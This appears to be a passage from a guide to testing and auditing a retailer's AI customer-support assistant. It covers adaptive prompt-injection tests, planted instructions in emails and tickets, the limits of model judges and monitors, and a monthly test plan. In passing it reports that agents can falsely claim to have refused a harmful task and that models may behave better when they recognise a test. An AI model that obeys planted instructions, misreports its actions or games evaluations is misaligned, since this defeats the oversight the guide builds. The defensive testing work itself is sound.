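These figures from adaptive attacks are useful for comparing defences and finding weak points, but they don't predict how often attacks on a deployed agent will succeed. *AutoPI* gives its attacker the user's task and feedback after each attempt, while most real attackers know less and risk discovery every time they fail.

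A failed search for attacks can also mislead. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method of training models to resist injections and tests a model trained this way against an adaptive attacker. The attacker never received a useful signal to learn from, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. If a tester finds no successful attack on the support assistant, the test report should state how many attempts they made and which techniques they tried.

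Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request named no action and left the agent to follow whatever the content said. The retailer's standing instruction, roughly "deal with this email", is that kind of request. A public benchmark full of precisely worded tasks would therefore make the assistant look safer than it is, so the retailer should write attack tests from its own support tickets.

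### Lessons from an international test of agents

AgentDojo doesn't test the data-flow map, the trace or the team leaders. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks on abilities such as recording a run, linking claims to evidence, tracking memory and recovering from errors. None covered the complete chain of provenance. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting papers and rated them without an independent second rater, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside their catalogue. Still, the retailer can't expect to find a ready-made benchmark and has to rely on its own reconstruction drills.

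Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission worked out some of the practical problems of such tests in a joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two models as agents on leaks and fraud in nine languages. Two other models judged the results, and people then checked the judgements. The exercise focused more on the testing methods than on the models' scores.

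Their pass rules prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing. When a harmless task came with a planted instruction, an agent failed if it carried out any part of the instruction or refused the task. The retailer could copy this rule and fail any reply that tells Maya nothing, even if the reply also gives the attacker nothing.

The institutes judged the whole run, including the tool calls and the agent's reasoning. This catches an agent that completes a harmful task and then states that it refused. They also allowed a "not applicable" result for technical failures and excluded those cases when calculating how often human and model judges disagreed. That is sensible, but a tester should report how many there were, because a test that crashes whenever an attack starts to succeed could otherwise seem to have found no problem.

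Tests should measure how many unsafe runs a model judge misses, as well as how often it disagrees with people. If 10 of 100 runs are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it disagrees with people only 10% of the time but misses every unsafe run. People in the exercise could see the models' judgements while making their own, which may have increased agreement. The retailer's human checkers should therefore decide before they see the software's answer.

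The institutes used simulated tools so that no test could cause real harm, though this made the tests less realistic. Some of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, but its answers varied between runs, so the institutes wrote fixed tools by hand to make the results comparable. The retailer can use the same kind of simulated payment service for attack tests, and keep live tests for the keys, alerts and people that a simulation can't represent. Its customers write in several languages, so its planted emails should be in those languages too.

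Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models sometimes do this, and that it may happen more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A planted ticket from "Test Customer 1" could therefore produce better behaviour than the same ticket from an ordinary name. Hard limits in code are easier to test because they work the same way whether or not the model recognises the test.

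### Documented controls and working controls

An auditor can accept a written policy as proof that a control exists. Showing that it works takes a result.

| Control | Proof that it is documented | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow map | A dated map with named owners | Markers turned up only at declared destinations |
| Traces | A logging policy and one good example | A newcomer reconstructed 18 of 20 outputs drawn at random |
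| Approval gate | A rule that refunds above £200 need approval | Reviewers refused 20 of 25 planted requests |
| Halting | A written procedure and a phone number | The payment service rejected the assistant's key four minutes after a surprise alert |

Outside assessments differ in the kind of proof they require. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI. To certify a company, auditors check whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, monitors its systems and corrects problems. An audit can reveal that nobody owns a control or has ever tested it. But the standard sets no minimum catch rate, so a certified company may still have reviewers who approve everything.

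AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, also calls for repeated technical tests by outsiders. This makes a certificate more informative about the agent, but only about the version and attacks tested. A customer given either certificate should ask for its scope and the test results. If it covers the company's head office systems and the support assistant was added later, it may not apply to the assistant.

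On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice at the financial firms it regulates. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and had no clear way to escalate problems. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their audit records, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also warned against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise.

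Even a good initial test can go out of date. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA wants firms to report significant near-misses as well as failures, and thinks agents need continuous assurance. If a team leader at the retailer approved a planted refund, the retailer should review that approval as it would a real near-miss.

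The FCA also prefers evidence of results. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) lists the FCA's concern about firms that explain how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes for customers. In one good example, a firm used AI to reword its answers to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

The examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its own testing programmes. They show which weaknesses exist but not how common they are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out that they create no new requirements. They don't apply to an ordinary retailer, but it can still use them as a checklist.

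METR's review of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can conclude from documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, and describes tests of the company's internal monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

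A retailer could make the same mistake by treating a clean record as proof that its controls work. If its assistant has never paid a fraudulent refund, the controls may be good, or no competent fraudster may have tried, and the retailer can only tell which by testing them.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. An organisation that hires an outside tester will learn more if it grants access to the live system and agrees beforehand to let the tester publish an unfavourable result.

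### A test plan for the support assistant

The tester should be someone who doesn't run the assistant and whose bonus doesn't depend on it. The plan probably takes that person about two days a month. If the retailer can't spare the time, it should start with the daily check and the halt drill, which take little time and expose the most dangerous failures. The tester reports each failed test to the control's owner and repeats it after the repair. The tester also repeats the relevant tests whenever a model, tool or permission changes, even if they aren't due.

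| Test | When | What the tester does | What to report | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | Every day | Sends one harmless forbidden call through each route to a tool | Routes that blocked and logged the call | Any route that did neither or only one |
| Declared flows | Every night | Has software compare traffic with the map | Share declared, and flows closed | An undeclared flow without a decision after a week |
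| Marked records | Every quarter | Plants ten invented customers and searches for them a month later | Undeclared destinations, and estimated unknown flows | A marker at any undeclared destination |
| Reconstruction | Every month | Draws ten refunds and ten replies, and adds two staged tickets | Share completed, median and longest time | A refund nobody can explain, or a wrong answer on a staged ticket |
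| Missing records | Every quarter | Removes a middle entry, a last entry and a whole run from the test copy | Which changes people noticed, and how soon | Any change unnoticed after 24 hours |
| Planted refunds | 25 working days, twice a year | Adds one false request a day and sends it to every reviewer | Catch and false alarm rates with intervals, and requests that all reviewers missed | Lower end of the catch-rate interval below the break-even rate |
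| Halt drill | Every quarter, once a year at a weekend | Raises a false alert, then tries every key | Time for each stage, and calls that took effect | Any key or queued refund that still works after five minutes |
| Attack test | Before each change of model, tool or system prompt | Runs fixed attacks, then adaptive ones with up to 150 attempts per goal, on simulated tools | Goals reached, attempts, techniques tried, and genuine tickets completed | Any wrongful refund or leak of another customer's data |
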